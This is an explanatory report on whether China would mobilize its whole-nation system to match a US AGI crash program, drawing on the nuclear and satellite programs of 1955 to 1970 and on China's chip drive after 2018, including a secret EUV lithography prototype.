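# Would China Answer a US AGI Crash Program with Its Own? The Whole-Nation System and Its Consequences for Safety

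## What are China's whole-nation system and a US AGI crash program?

China's whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*) is the practice of concentrating state and social resources on a goal the Communist Party leadership has chosen. The Party used it under Mao to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. Since about 2019 it has promoted an updated version aimed at technologies that foreign governments can withhold, especially semiconductors. Some analysts predict that the United States could prompt China to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) the next goal. In their scenario, the US government declares a crash program to build AGI first, and Beijing decides that it must not come second and directs the whole-nation system to the same task.

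A crash program is a government-led, urgent and heavily funded effort to reach a technical goal before a rival does. A matching program is a Chinese crash program started in response to an American one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans, but since September 2026 US officials have also used the word for AI of any kind, so some of their statements are easy to misread. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, and it depends on advanced chips and the electricity to power them. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to follow the aims, values or authority that its developers intend. Whether China would start a matching program matters for safety as well as geopolitics, because two governments in a hurry might build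 a very capable system before anyone knows how to align it reliably.

### The old system and the new one

The term "whole-nation system" comes from classical Chinese and conveys the subordination of the individual to the nation. Chinese speakers also use it for the way the state picks and trains Olympic athletes. The term is vague about mechanisms, as Naughton, Cheung and colleagues point out in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (2023). In the Mao-era form, planners commandeered the scarcest specialists and equipment, gave them almost unlimited resources, and assembled teams from different ministries to serve one national objective. This produced impressive results on a few military goals and relied heavily on absorbing and reverse-engineering foreign technology.

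That method is poorly suited to a market economy with scores of priority technologies, and officials had begun adapting it before Xi Jinping took power. In the early 2010s they applied the phrase "new-style whole-of-nation system" to 16 "megaprojects" under a science plan that ran from 2006 to 2020. The Party made the new whole-nation system an official objective in October 2019, and in September 2022 Xi presided over a resolution on improving it. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* ("new national system" is another translation of the same Chinese phrase) links the 2019 push to the fear that the United States and its allies would shut China out of semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI.

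Officially, the new element is the role of the market. The 2022 resolution gives markets the "decisive role" in allocating resources and calls for government to make better use of its own role. That wording is vague, but the working arrangements are clearer. According to Naughton and colleagues, the government names a target, usually a finished product and less often a particular technical achievement. It then makes a lead organization, most often a state-owned firm or a research institute, responsible for the result. The lead organization builds a consortium of laboratories, universities and companies and divides the work among them, often by contract. Research institutes earn rewards for meeting technical targets, and academic publications count for less. Officials may also post a technical problem publicly and invite firms, institutes or individuals to propose a solution. Some local governments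 have also asked residents to help identify technologies that qualify as bottlenecks.

This account is partly a reconstruction, because the Chinese government generally treats the organizational details as classified and has never published an authoritative list of the consortia. Working from scattered Chinese sources, Naughton and colleagues estimate that there are as many as fifty national projects and hundreds of provincial consortia.

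Chinese specialists also say the system does not suit every hard problem. Li Zhe, of the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, reserves it for breakthroughs that national strategy requires and considers it generally unsuitable for innovation driven by market competition or for free exploration in basic research. AGI is hard to place in these categories. A government could call it a strategic necessity, but companies competing for customers do much of the work, and nobody can specify the finished product the way engineers can specify a missile.

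In a January 2026 speech, Xi still urged officials to break technology bottlenecks through a "whole-of-nation" approach, but he also warned provincial governments against rushing recklessly into new industries all at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026).

### How a goal moves down the chain

At the top, Xi and the Party's Central Committee set priorities through congress reports, five-year plans and directives. Directly below them is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in March 2023. It absorbed three "leading small groups", coordinating bodies that had worked under the State Council, China's cabinet. The change moved the overall design of science policy from the government to the Party. The new body also has more power than those groups had, because a commission can make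 policy and issue regulations in its own name, while a leading small group mostly coordinates.

Under the official reform plan, the commission exercises the Party's leadership over science, guides reform of the research system, deliberates on national strategies and plans, sets major research tasks, allocates resources to national laboratories, and promotes the integration of military and civilian research. The Ministry of Science and Technology houses and staffs its office. Naughton and colleagues count it as the fourth top-level body of this type in the history of the People's Republic. The earlier three followed the split with the Soviet Union, the sanctions after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, and the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They read the new commission as a response to American sanctions. This pattern of external shock followed by central mobilization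 gives the prediction some initial plausibility, but a rival's research program is a different sort of provocation from a diplomatic split, sanctions or a bombing.

One of their case studies, on gallium nitride, shows how the lower links work. Gallium nitride is a semiconductor material suited to high power and high frequencies, and is used in 5G base stations, electric vehicles and military equipment. The leadership placed this class of semiconductors among the "cutting-edge" fields of the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025. (The commission did not exist when the project took shape. Today it would weigh gallium nitride against scores of other projects that need the same laboratories.) The industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned firms then put millimeter-wave devices made on 4-to-6-inch gallium nitride on a list of 16 key products for 2022. Applicants had to own the core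 intellectual property and lead the domestic field in performance, so that no foreign government could block the result.

A national innovation center belonging to China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company, was given the lead role after the science ministry approved the center's creation. Its consortium has 21 members: four national technology innovation centers, four research institutes, two universities and 11 enterprises. Only two of the enterprises are private, which is few for a system whose novelty is supposed to be the role it gives the market.

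In the Jamestown Foundation's outline of the system, policy banks and venture funds channel money into strategic industries, while local governments host science parks and manufacturing bases and attract firms to them. The gallium nitride center has six regional branches, four of which work on the project. Local governments also start their own consortia, and Zhejiang province alone announced plans for fifty between 2023 and 2027. These can compete with national projects for the same engineers and funds, and the science ministry has to decide which to support.

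Beijing regards the system as a success. Xi has credited it with the Chang'e-4 and Chang'e-5 lunar missions, which included the first Chinese landing on the far side of the moon. Official accounts add the Beidou navigation satellites, the C919 passenger jet, quantum communications, deep-sea exploration and the response to the pandemic. These are Beijing's own claims and deserve some discounting. The list mixes results from several generations of policy: Chang'e-4 landed in January 2019, months before the Party made the new system an official objective, and work on Beidou and the C919 began long before that. The list also omits failures and gives no estimate of what the same money would have achieved under another system. In *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, Groenewegen-Lau doubts that the state can integrate research resources as easily as the doctrine implies, because universities and research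 institutes are poorly connected to the industry that would have to use their findings.

### The American proposal

The idea of a US crash program comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body that Congress created in October 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. In November 2024, the USCC made a new proposal the first of its technology recommendations. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

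The commission attached two measures. One would give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The other would have the secretary of defense assign a "DX rating" to items that the AI industry needs. DX is the higher of two priority ratings in US defense procurement, and suppliers must fill DX orders before all others. A maker of chips or power equipment could therefore have to serve the AGI program before its commercial customers.

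The recommendation includes no budget, deadline or lead agency. The commission also defines AGI more strictly than usual, as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second condition is closer to superintelligence.

Two commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, explained the plan to Axios early in 2025. Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to the other members, said the program would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and compared it with the Apollo program and the original Manhattan Project, both of which relied on industry. Under this model, the government would provide money and priority, private laboratories would do the work, and the executive branch would settle the details. Asked about the danger that humans might lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way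 but preferred that the US government have the capability before China's did. Schriver worried more about complacency than about a lack of regulation. Kuiken also argued that Washington should assume China might be further ahead than US intelligence knew. This argument would justify starting a program without evidence of a Chinese one, and a planner in Beijing could apply the same reasoning to the United States.

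### Genesis, and whether anything fits the definition

On November 24, 2025, a year after the commission's report, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an order that describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and places it in a race for dominance in AI. Genesis otherwise has little in common with the commission's proposal, because it is a program to apply AI to science and the order never mentions AGI. The order directs the Energy Department to build a shared platform from its supercomputers, federal datasets and laboratory equipment, train models for particular scientific fields, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in areas such as biotechnology, critical materials and nuclear energy, and 270 days to try to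 demonstrate the platform on one of them. McKenzie (2025) reported that the department's stated aim was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

The participants differ too. In July 2026 federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects under the mission (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Universities lead 168 of those projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (*美国正式启动创世纪计划*, 2026). Kuiken's version would instead have put AI companies at the center.

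Genesis also isn't funded like a crash program. The order makes its work dependent on congressional appropriations. By November 2026, its director, Darío Gil, had been asking Congress for more money for months, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). He was also rejecting reports that the office had diverted other research funds to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Genesis could still matter to a later crash program, because computing partnerships and security rules would already be in place.

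Other developments in 2026 come no closer to a crash program. In June, Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) that Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies, but owning shares in a company does not give it a national goal or a deadline. The USCC, which Schriver and Kuiken now chair and vice-chair, published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18. Among the report's 30 recommendations, the AI proposals that Radio Free Asia highlights in *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) are defensive: security reviews for Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) in sensitive uses, and proof from chip exporters that sales to China do not crowd out American needs.

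As of early December 2026, no publicly announced US program fits the definition of a crash program for AGI. A classified effort or funding inside a defense bill could exist without much press coverage, so this finding covers only declared programs, as does the prediction.

The US government's vocabulary makes this less clear. The home page of the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. The same site applies the term to school lessons, data center permits and technology exports, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses it for a portfolio of 297 science projects. In its ordinary sense, the term would mean something more ambitious than the commission proposed, and Chinese readers could take the slogan literally.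 The Huxiu article, however, explains that Genesis is not about training a bigger chatbot, although its headline calls the mission the Manhattan Project of the AI era.

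## How did mobilization produce China's bombs and first satellite?

Between 1955 and 1970, China ran a crash program that built an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb, ballistic missiles and a satellite, even though the country was poor and had very few nuclear physicists. The effort is known in Chinese as "two bombs, one satellite", where one "bomb" means nuclear weapons and the other means missiles. Chen (2025), in *Tackling Crucial Scientific and Technical Research Tasks Guaranteed by National System*, ranks the nuclear part among the clearest cases of the whole-nation system at work. Anyone who expects Beijing to match an American AGI program can point to this precedent.

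### The decision of January 1955

Mao Zedong wanted an atomic bomb, although he had called it a "paper tiger" in 1946. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, use Chinese and Russian archives to trace how he pursued one. In early 1950 Stalin showed Mao a film of the first Soviet test to advertise Soviet protection, but it made Mao more determined to have his own bomb. In October 1954 he asked the new Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help. Khrushchev was surprised. He advised Mao to spend the money on the economy and rely on the Soviet nuclear umbrella, then offered a small research reactor. Meanwhile, Chinese geologists had found uranium. On January 15, 1955, Party leaders heard reports from two geology officials and the physicist Qian Sanqiang, and approved a weapons program. Mao told them that China would succeed with Soviet help and could succeed without it.

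American nuclear threats are part of the explanation for China's decision to build the bomb in January 1955, though some of the evidence is doubtful or dates from after the decision. *Asymmetric Catch-up in Strategic Battlefields* (Jiao and Sun 2025), which stays close to the official account, traces the program to US threats during the Korean War. The US secretary of state later claimed to have sent one of those threats through India's prime minister, who denied carrying it, so it may never have reached Beijing. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US documents, gives most weight to the Taiwan Strait crisis, which began in September 1954. But President Eisenhower did not publicly threaten nuclear strikes until March 1955, two months after the decision, as Kulacki (2020) notes in *The Taiwan Strait Crisis 1954-58*. Mao's remark that China needed the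 bomb if it did not want to be bullied dates from April 1956. Chansoria (2013) suggests that the beliefs of Mao's revolutionary generation might have led to the bomb even without the crises.

The threats probably hastened a decision that Mao already leaned toward, while uranium and Soviet help made it practical. This history is weaker evidence than it seems that China would answer a US AGI crash program with its own. The United States had possessed the bomb since 1945, but the People's Republic existed for more than five years before its leaders approved a program. They also had a war to fight and hardly any physicists. They eventually responded to years of confrontation with a nuclear-armed enemy.

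### Soviet help and its withdrawal

By 1958 China and the Soviet Union had signed six nuclear agreements, which covered nearly the whole chain from uranium mining to test explosions. The early ones concerned peaceful research. The Soviet Union supplied a 7,000-kilowatt reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and more than 130 Chinese scientists went to work at a joint institute in Dubna, outside Moscow. In October 1957, after Mao had backed Khrushchev against rivals in the Soviet leadership, Moscow also agreed to provide weapons aid, promising enrichment equipment, sample missiles and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. A former Chinese vice minister remembered more than 1,000 Soviet nuclear specialists in the nuclear ministry alone, while Russian sources give 640 for the whole program.

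The Soviet Union held back its best technology. Its bomb specialists could lecture only on a 1951 design, and the R-2 missile it delivered, an improved German V-2, was already out of Soviet service. Even so, 1,357 Chinese soldiers had learned to handle surface-to-surface missiles by July 1958.

Relations soured that summer when China shelled the island of Jinmen without consulting Moscow and then stalled on a Soviet request to study an American missile that China had recovered. On June 20, 1959, the Soviet leadership wrote that it would not deliver the bomb model for the time being, citing test-ban talks with the West. By August 23, 1960, every Soviet nuclear specialist had gone home, taking important blueprints. Of the 30 industrial projects Moscow had promised, nine were complete that September and another nine were shut down for lack of equipment and materials. China code-named its first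 bomb 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter, and Premier Zhou Enlai told the nuclear ministry to start from the beginning and allow eight years.

How much credit the Soviet Union deserves is still a sensitive question. The official version, which Shanghai Jiao Tong University repeats, is that Chinese scientists relied entirely on their own strength and needed little money or time. Jiao and Sun are less consistent. They quote Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who oversaw the weapons effort, as saying that Moscow provided many key technologies, but later assert that China received no core technology from abroad. John Lewis and Xue Litai take a middle position in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), the best-known Western history. According to Publishers Weekly's summary, they hold that the Soviets played a critical role at the start but that the Chinese did most of the work without foreign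 help. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements.

The last two judgments are compatible. Soviet aid gave China a nuclear industry and people who could run it, and Chinese scientists then designed a bomb without the model the Soviets had promised. The official version fits the years after 1960 reasonably well but fits the five years before badly. The same is true of the argument in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) that the strategic weapons sector pursued original innovation because it could not get foreign technology.

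### The dispute over continuing

The Soviet experts left during a famine. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to rush industrialization, had wrecked the economy, and at least 30 million people starved to death, according to *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026), a review of recent books on the nuclear program. China kept spending generously on the bomb throughout.

Many officials wanted to stop the nuclear weapons program. At a defense industry meeting in Beidaihe in the summer of 1961, the departments that manufactured weapons proposed setting nuclear arms aside to work on conventional ones. The research departments replied that abandoning a project halfway was the worst option. Jiao and Sun quote a later recollection that describes the case for waiting until the economy had recovered as reasonable. Nie argued for continuing and wrote to Mao on August 20 to make his case. Mao and Zhou supported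 him. That autumn, General Zhang Aiping toured the nuclear sites and reported that a bomb was possible in 1964 if the program got what it needed.

The public had no part in this. In Hong Kong, then a British colony, the novelist Louis Cha could write that China should put its economy before nuclear weapons. Marshal Chen Yi said the country could do without trousers but not without the bomb.

Continuing the program also required cuts. Chen records that the Institute of Atomic Energy, the program's main research center, shed nearly 2,000 staff during the famine years and sent most of them to new units of the nuclear ministry. Work on nuclear power stations and on medical and agricultural uses stopped or shrank. The episode is the best evidence that the Chinese system can hold to a goal despite terrible suffering, and it shows how few people had to agree to continue.

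### One authority above the ministries

In 1962 the nuclear ministry proposed a two-year plan to test an atomic bomb in 1964. Mao approved it, and the Politburo set up a 15-member special committee to carry it out, with Zhou as chairman alongside seven vice premiers and seven ministers. Chinese ministries usually coordinated slowly, and a factory under one ministry had little reason to put another's order first. The committee could settle such conflicts itself. It was to supervise production and weapons research, make the ministries cooperate, check their progress, and move people, materials and money wherever the plan required. At its second meeting, on November 29, 1962, it made the atomic bomb the top priority among advanced weapons.

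The bomb had priority for resources before the committee existed. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes guidelines from July 1958 that put it ahead of competing construction. In December 1959 the leadership also set up a central group for new materials, which decided what the weapons needed and arranged research, trial production and manufacture.

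The state assigned scientists to their posts. The leadership picked a scientist to lead a task and then supplied the team and the equipment, a method Jia, Ying and Liu (2022) call "appointing generals and assigning them troops" (*点将配兵*). The nuclear ministry's weapons institute, founded in 1958, got leading physicists such as Wang Ganchang, Peng Huanwu and Deng Jiaxian in this way. Between 1959 and July 1965, the Institute of Atomic Energy transferred 914 scientific and technical staff to other parts of the program and trained another 1,706 people for the nuclear ministry. The program also paid well. A physicist who joined its Qinghai base in 1964 later described salaries several times those of physicists outside, plus access to rationed liquor.

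Jiang (2025) divides the participants into five "armies": industrial ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, universities, defense research bodies and local institutions. The Academy alone committed more than 30 institutes and took on over 300 research projects. The work was spread across distant sites: uranium enrichment in Lanzhou, in Gansu province; weapons design and assembly in Qinghai; the test site at Lop Nur in Xinjiang; and research on the chemistry of nuclear fuel at an institute in Changchun, in the far northeast. Before 1961 the ministry simply handed topics to the Academy's institutes, but from then on it explained its technical problems to them and worked out solutions with them.

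Sources give different staff totals for the Academy's physics institute, which became the Institute of Atomic Energy in 1958. Shen and Xia, relying on an interview, report that the number of nuclear physicists there rose from about 60 to 6,000 between May 1957 and November 1959. Chen reports 377 research and technical staff at the end of 1956 and 1,884 staff with college degrees in early 1960. The 6,000 probably includes all employees.

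China pursued several technical routes at once where it could afford to. Soviet-era plans had included both enriched uranium and plutonium, the two materials that can fuel an atomic bomb. When money ran short, the leadership prioritized uranium and made the work it required "first-line tasks". This included making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. Plutonium research continued at a lower priority. According to a biography of Qian Sanqiang from Tsinghua University Press, he set up one theoretical and one experimental group to study the hydrogen bomb in the early 1960s, before China had tested an atomic bomb.

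### The tests, the satellite and the bill

China exploded its first atomic bomb at Lop Nur on October 16, 1964, a little over five years after Zhou had given the program eight years to build one. In October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead, and the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that Mao and Zhou authorized this risky test. China tested its first hydrogen bomb on June 17, 1967, two years and eight months after its first atomic bomb.

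The satellite program is in one respect a closer parallel to the AGI prediction than the bombs are, because another country's achievement prompted it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. In May 1958 Mao announced that China would make satellites too, and the Academy drew up a plan and formed a team, but little came of it for six years. Then, at the end of 1964, the space physicist Zhao Jiuzhang wrote to Zhou that satellites would serve defense directly, and that work on them would support intercontinental missiles and help develop advanced industry. With the atomic bomb finished, the special committee could turn to missiles and satellites. Liu (2019) describes how the Academy coordinated the technical work, built the satellite and set up the ground tracking system. China launched the satellite on April 24, 1970. Sputnik had prompted Mao's announcement, but a working program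 had to wait for a military argument and free capacity.

The phrase "little money" understates what China spent. Zhao reports that the nuclear program consumed more than half of China's defense research and development budget between 1965 and 1979. That figure doesn't show the total spent, and it leaves out the famine years, when money was most urgently needed elsewhere. People in the weapons program also suffered during the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao launched in 1966. Between 1969 and 1971, the Party persecuted about 80 percent of managers at the nuclear research and manufacturing facilities and about 90 percent of their senior and mid-level scientists and technicians. The director of the Qinghai base was among those who died.

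The institutions changed much more in China than its weapons. *China's Techno-Warriors* (Feigenbaum 2003) uses this history to explain how the military gained such a powerful role in the country's economic and institutional development. Strategic programs lost money and status under Deng Xiaoping. Cheung says their defense side revived with a drive to develop secret weapons after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade. He sees the commission that Xi created in 2023 as an almost complete return to the Party-led command of the Cold War.

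### How well the comparison with AGI holds

Chinese planners in 1955 knew that an atomic bomb would work, because three countries had already exploded one. Jiao and Sun note that the underlying science was no secret by then. The same was true of the hydrogen bomb and, after Sputnik, of the satellite. When China's leaders kept paying for the bomb through a famine, they at least knew that one could be built. Recent progress in AI may be encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that AGI can be built. An American success would show that it can. The precedent therefore fits a China that copies a finished American AGI better than one that starts racing as soon as Washington announces a program.

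A successful bomb was also easy to recognize because it exploded, and engineers could work backward from the explosion to a list of materials, components and measurements for the special committee to rank. AGI is defined in words and has no agreed test. A system might outperform experts in some fields and fail in others, and a ministry under pressure could announce success early. Li and Yu (2023), of Fudan University, describe the old projects as having a single clear goal, a named person or body responsible for it, and no economic limit on resources, and they doubt that such projects are a suitable model for the new whole-nation system. They class the Manhattan Project and Apollo with these projects, so the difficulty applies equally to the American proposal.

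China needed foreign inputs to build the bomb, and for about five years the Soviet Union supplied them. When the Soviets withdrew in 1960, much of their equipment stayed, and China had its own uranium to process. A Chinese AGI program would depend on advanced chips, which the United States is trying to deny it, and no friendly country could supply replacements the way the Soviet Union had supplied a nuclear industry. Developers also need new chips every few years, whereas the Lanzhou plant could keep enriching uranium once it worked. But Chinese planners now expect to lose access to Western technology permanently, according to Cheung, so a cutoff would not catch them halfway through construction as the Soviet withdrawal did.

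In Mao's China, nuclear weapons experts worked for state institutes, and the state could move them to Qinghai with a transfer order. No private company had nuclear weapons knowledge that the state lacked. Much of today's AI expertise belongs to companies with their own investors and plans. The Jamestown Foundation's account of the new system describes firms as partners in shaping national strategy, whom the Party tries to align through political incentives. A new special committee could still give these companies orders, but their skill comes partly from competing with one another, and the 1960s offer no example of how to commandeer such businesses without damaging them.

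## How did China respond when the United States restricted its access to chips?

China's effort to make its own advanced chips is a modern test of the whole-nation system. Since 2018 the United States has used export controls, which limit sales of named technologies abroad, to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. Beijing responded by setting up state investment funds, recruiting engineers abroad and starting a secret project to copy the industry's most complicated machine. Private companies play a large part in this effort, so it is a better guide than China's atomic bomb program to how a Chinese AGI program might run. It is less useful for predicting whether Beijing would start one.

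### Chinese chip policy before 2018

China wanted to make its own chips long before the United States began restricting its access to them. One of the government's 16 earlier megaprojects covered chipmaking equipment. In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund for the industry, usually called the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants. Its first phase raised about 139 billion yuan. The goal was for China to meet 40 percent of its demand for chips in 2020 and 70 percent in 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* (2026). Factories in China supplied only about a sixth of the country's chips in 2020.

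The Chinese government already wanted domestic suppliers, and the American restrictions gave Chinese companies a reason to want them too. A Chinese chipmaker that could buy the best foreign machine had little reason to risk its output on an untried domestic one. Huawei, the electronics company, could order its best processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Once those foreign suppliers had to refuse Chinese orders, the companies needed domestic replacements.

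### US restrictions and Chinese responses, 2018 to 2026

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a large fine and replaced its board. Chinese leaders could see from this that a single US order could stop a major Chinese company.

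That year the United States also began pressing the Netherlands over extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) recounts how the pressure blocked a sale to China in 2019. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. From October 2022 the Commerce Department went beyond individual companies and restricted the whole country's access to advanced chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how the restrictions have expanded unevenly but steadily since then, partly to limit the compute that Chinese companies can use for frontier AI.

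| Date | US action | Chinese action around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Bans sales to ZTE from April to July; starts pressing the Netherlands over EUV machines | ZTE accepts the US terms |
| 2019 | Requires licenses for sales to Huawei; gets an EUV sale blocked | Government starts a recruitment drive abroad, raises a second Big Fund and makes the new whole-nation system an official objective |
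| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China | Party creates the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023; state investors found a lithography company that August |
| October 2023 | Tightens chip thresholds and extends controls to subsidiaries abroad | Government raises a third and larger Big Fund in 2024 |
| December 2024 | Blacklists about 140 more entities; restricts 24 types of equipment and high-bandwidth memory | Engineers complete an EUV prototype in early 2025 |
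| 2025 | Requires licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip, relents, then agrees to sales of the stronger H200 | Officials discourage companies from buying the H20 |
| April 2026 | House committee advances a bill to ban more lithography exports | State-owned company starts producing an older type of lithography machine by July |
| November 2026 | Restricts foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies | Too recent to judge |

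Timing alone doesn't prove that US restrictions caused China's actions. Officials were already raising money for the second fund in 2018, and the EUV prototype took years of work. The evidence for a link is stronger for the recruitment drive, which began in the same year as the Huawei listing and the blocked sale. It is also fairly strong for the new commission, which the Party created five months after the October 2022 controls. Naughton and colleagues interpret the commission as a response to sanctions.

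In 2025, Washington offered to sell China some chips again, but Chinese officials told companies to hold back on buying them. By then Beijing wanted domestic suppliers even when American ones were available, probably because it assumed that the US could cut off sales again, whether within months or under the next administration.

Congress might reduce that uncertainty by making the restrictions harder to lift. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on April 22, 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would ban exports of certain older lithography machines to all of China. It would also name five Chinese chip companies as restricted entities and give US allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Administrations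 can change the current controls at will, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the proposed ones as close to permanent.

The November 2026 rule covers a simpler way around the controls. Chinese companies could rent time abroad on Nvidia chips they could not legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will give companies based in China more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster.

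### Money, people and purchases

The Big Fund is the largest single instrument. Its second phase raised about 204 billion yuan in 2019, and its third raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, or $47.5 billion according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The three phases, each bigger than the one before, total almost 690 billion yuan. Cao (2026), in *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*, reported that the fund became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, in June 2026.

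Beijing has also been asking other investors for "patient capital", money that can wait years for a return. China Life, a state-owned insurer, planned a chip fund worth $737 million (Feng 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). A group of chip companies formed another, worth 3.91 billion yuan. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao 2026) connects that fund with tightening US controls. Both funds are small compared with the Big Fund, but they bring in investors who would normally expect quicker returns.

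Huawei coordinates much of the work. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes it as the center of a network of companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers, involved in every step from chip design to finished phones. Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior Chinese leaders on progress. By contrast, a state-owned company led the gallium nitride consortium, which included few private firms. Beijing is evidently willing to put a private company near the center of a national project if the company has the skills and has suffered from the sanctions. Chinese AI companies would meet the first condition, and some would meet both.

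Recruiters offered specialists abroad a signing bonus of at least 3 million yuan, or about $420,000, and help buying a home. Two people told Reuters that some recruits who had become citizens of other countries received Chinese passports without giving up their foreign ones, although China officially prohibits dual citizenship. Two Chinese employees of ASML in the Netherlands said Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. Some knowledge may also have reached China by less legitimate means. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with government support.

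Domestic toolmakers also need customers, because a machine improves only after a factory has run it for months and reported the problems. In 2026 SMIC's founder and the head of the equipment maker AMEC were still urging Chinese factories to try domestic tools, according to Tom's Hardware. Their appeals suggest that many factories still prefer foreign machines when they can get them. Officials have reportedly told chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, although no published rule requires this.

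China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, equal to 39 percent of the main suppliers' global revenue, according to a congressional report cited in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. Low and colleagues count about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV, imported between 2021 and 2024. Some of this was ordinary expansion and some was stockpiling by buyers who had good reason to order before the next restriction, but the totals don't show how much was each.

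### The prototype in Shenzhen

China's most ambitious response is its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine. A laser in an EUV machine hits molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns it into plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius, which emits EUV light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. An ASML machine costs around $250 million and has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

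In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The Chinese team had tried and failed to match that size, then made its machine many times larger to get more power.

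Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Many were Chinese-born and recently retired, so they had the knowledge but fewer professional ties to worry about. The people who described the project to Reuters thought it would have been nearly impossible without them. Parts came from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers through secondhand markets, and intermediary companies sometimes hid the real buyer. The prototype also used export-restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they successfully reassemble one.

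The secrecy resembles that of the weapons program. One ASML veteran received a generous signing bonus and an identity card with a false name. Inside, he recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases. The state classified the project under national security, and nobody outside was supposed to know what the engineers were building or even that they were there. Huawei employees on semiconductor teams often sleep at work and can't go home during the week. Managers keep the teams apart, so few people inside Huawei know how far the effort extends.

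State media say Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi who heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, runs the wider semiconductor strategy. The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

Optics are the main obstacle. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and the Chinese researchers have struggled to obtain comparable ones. An optics institute in Changchun, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the prototype operational by feeding EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need considerable refinement. In March 2025 the institute was advertising "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates.

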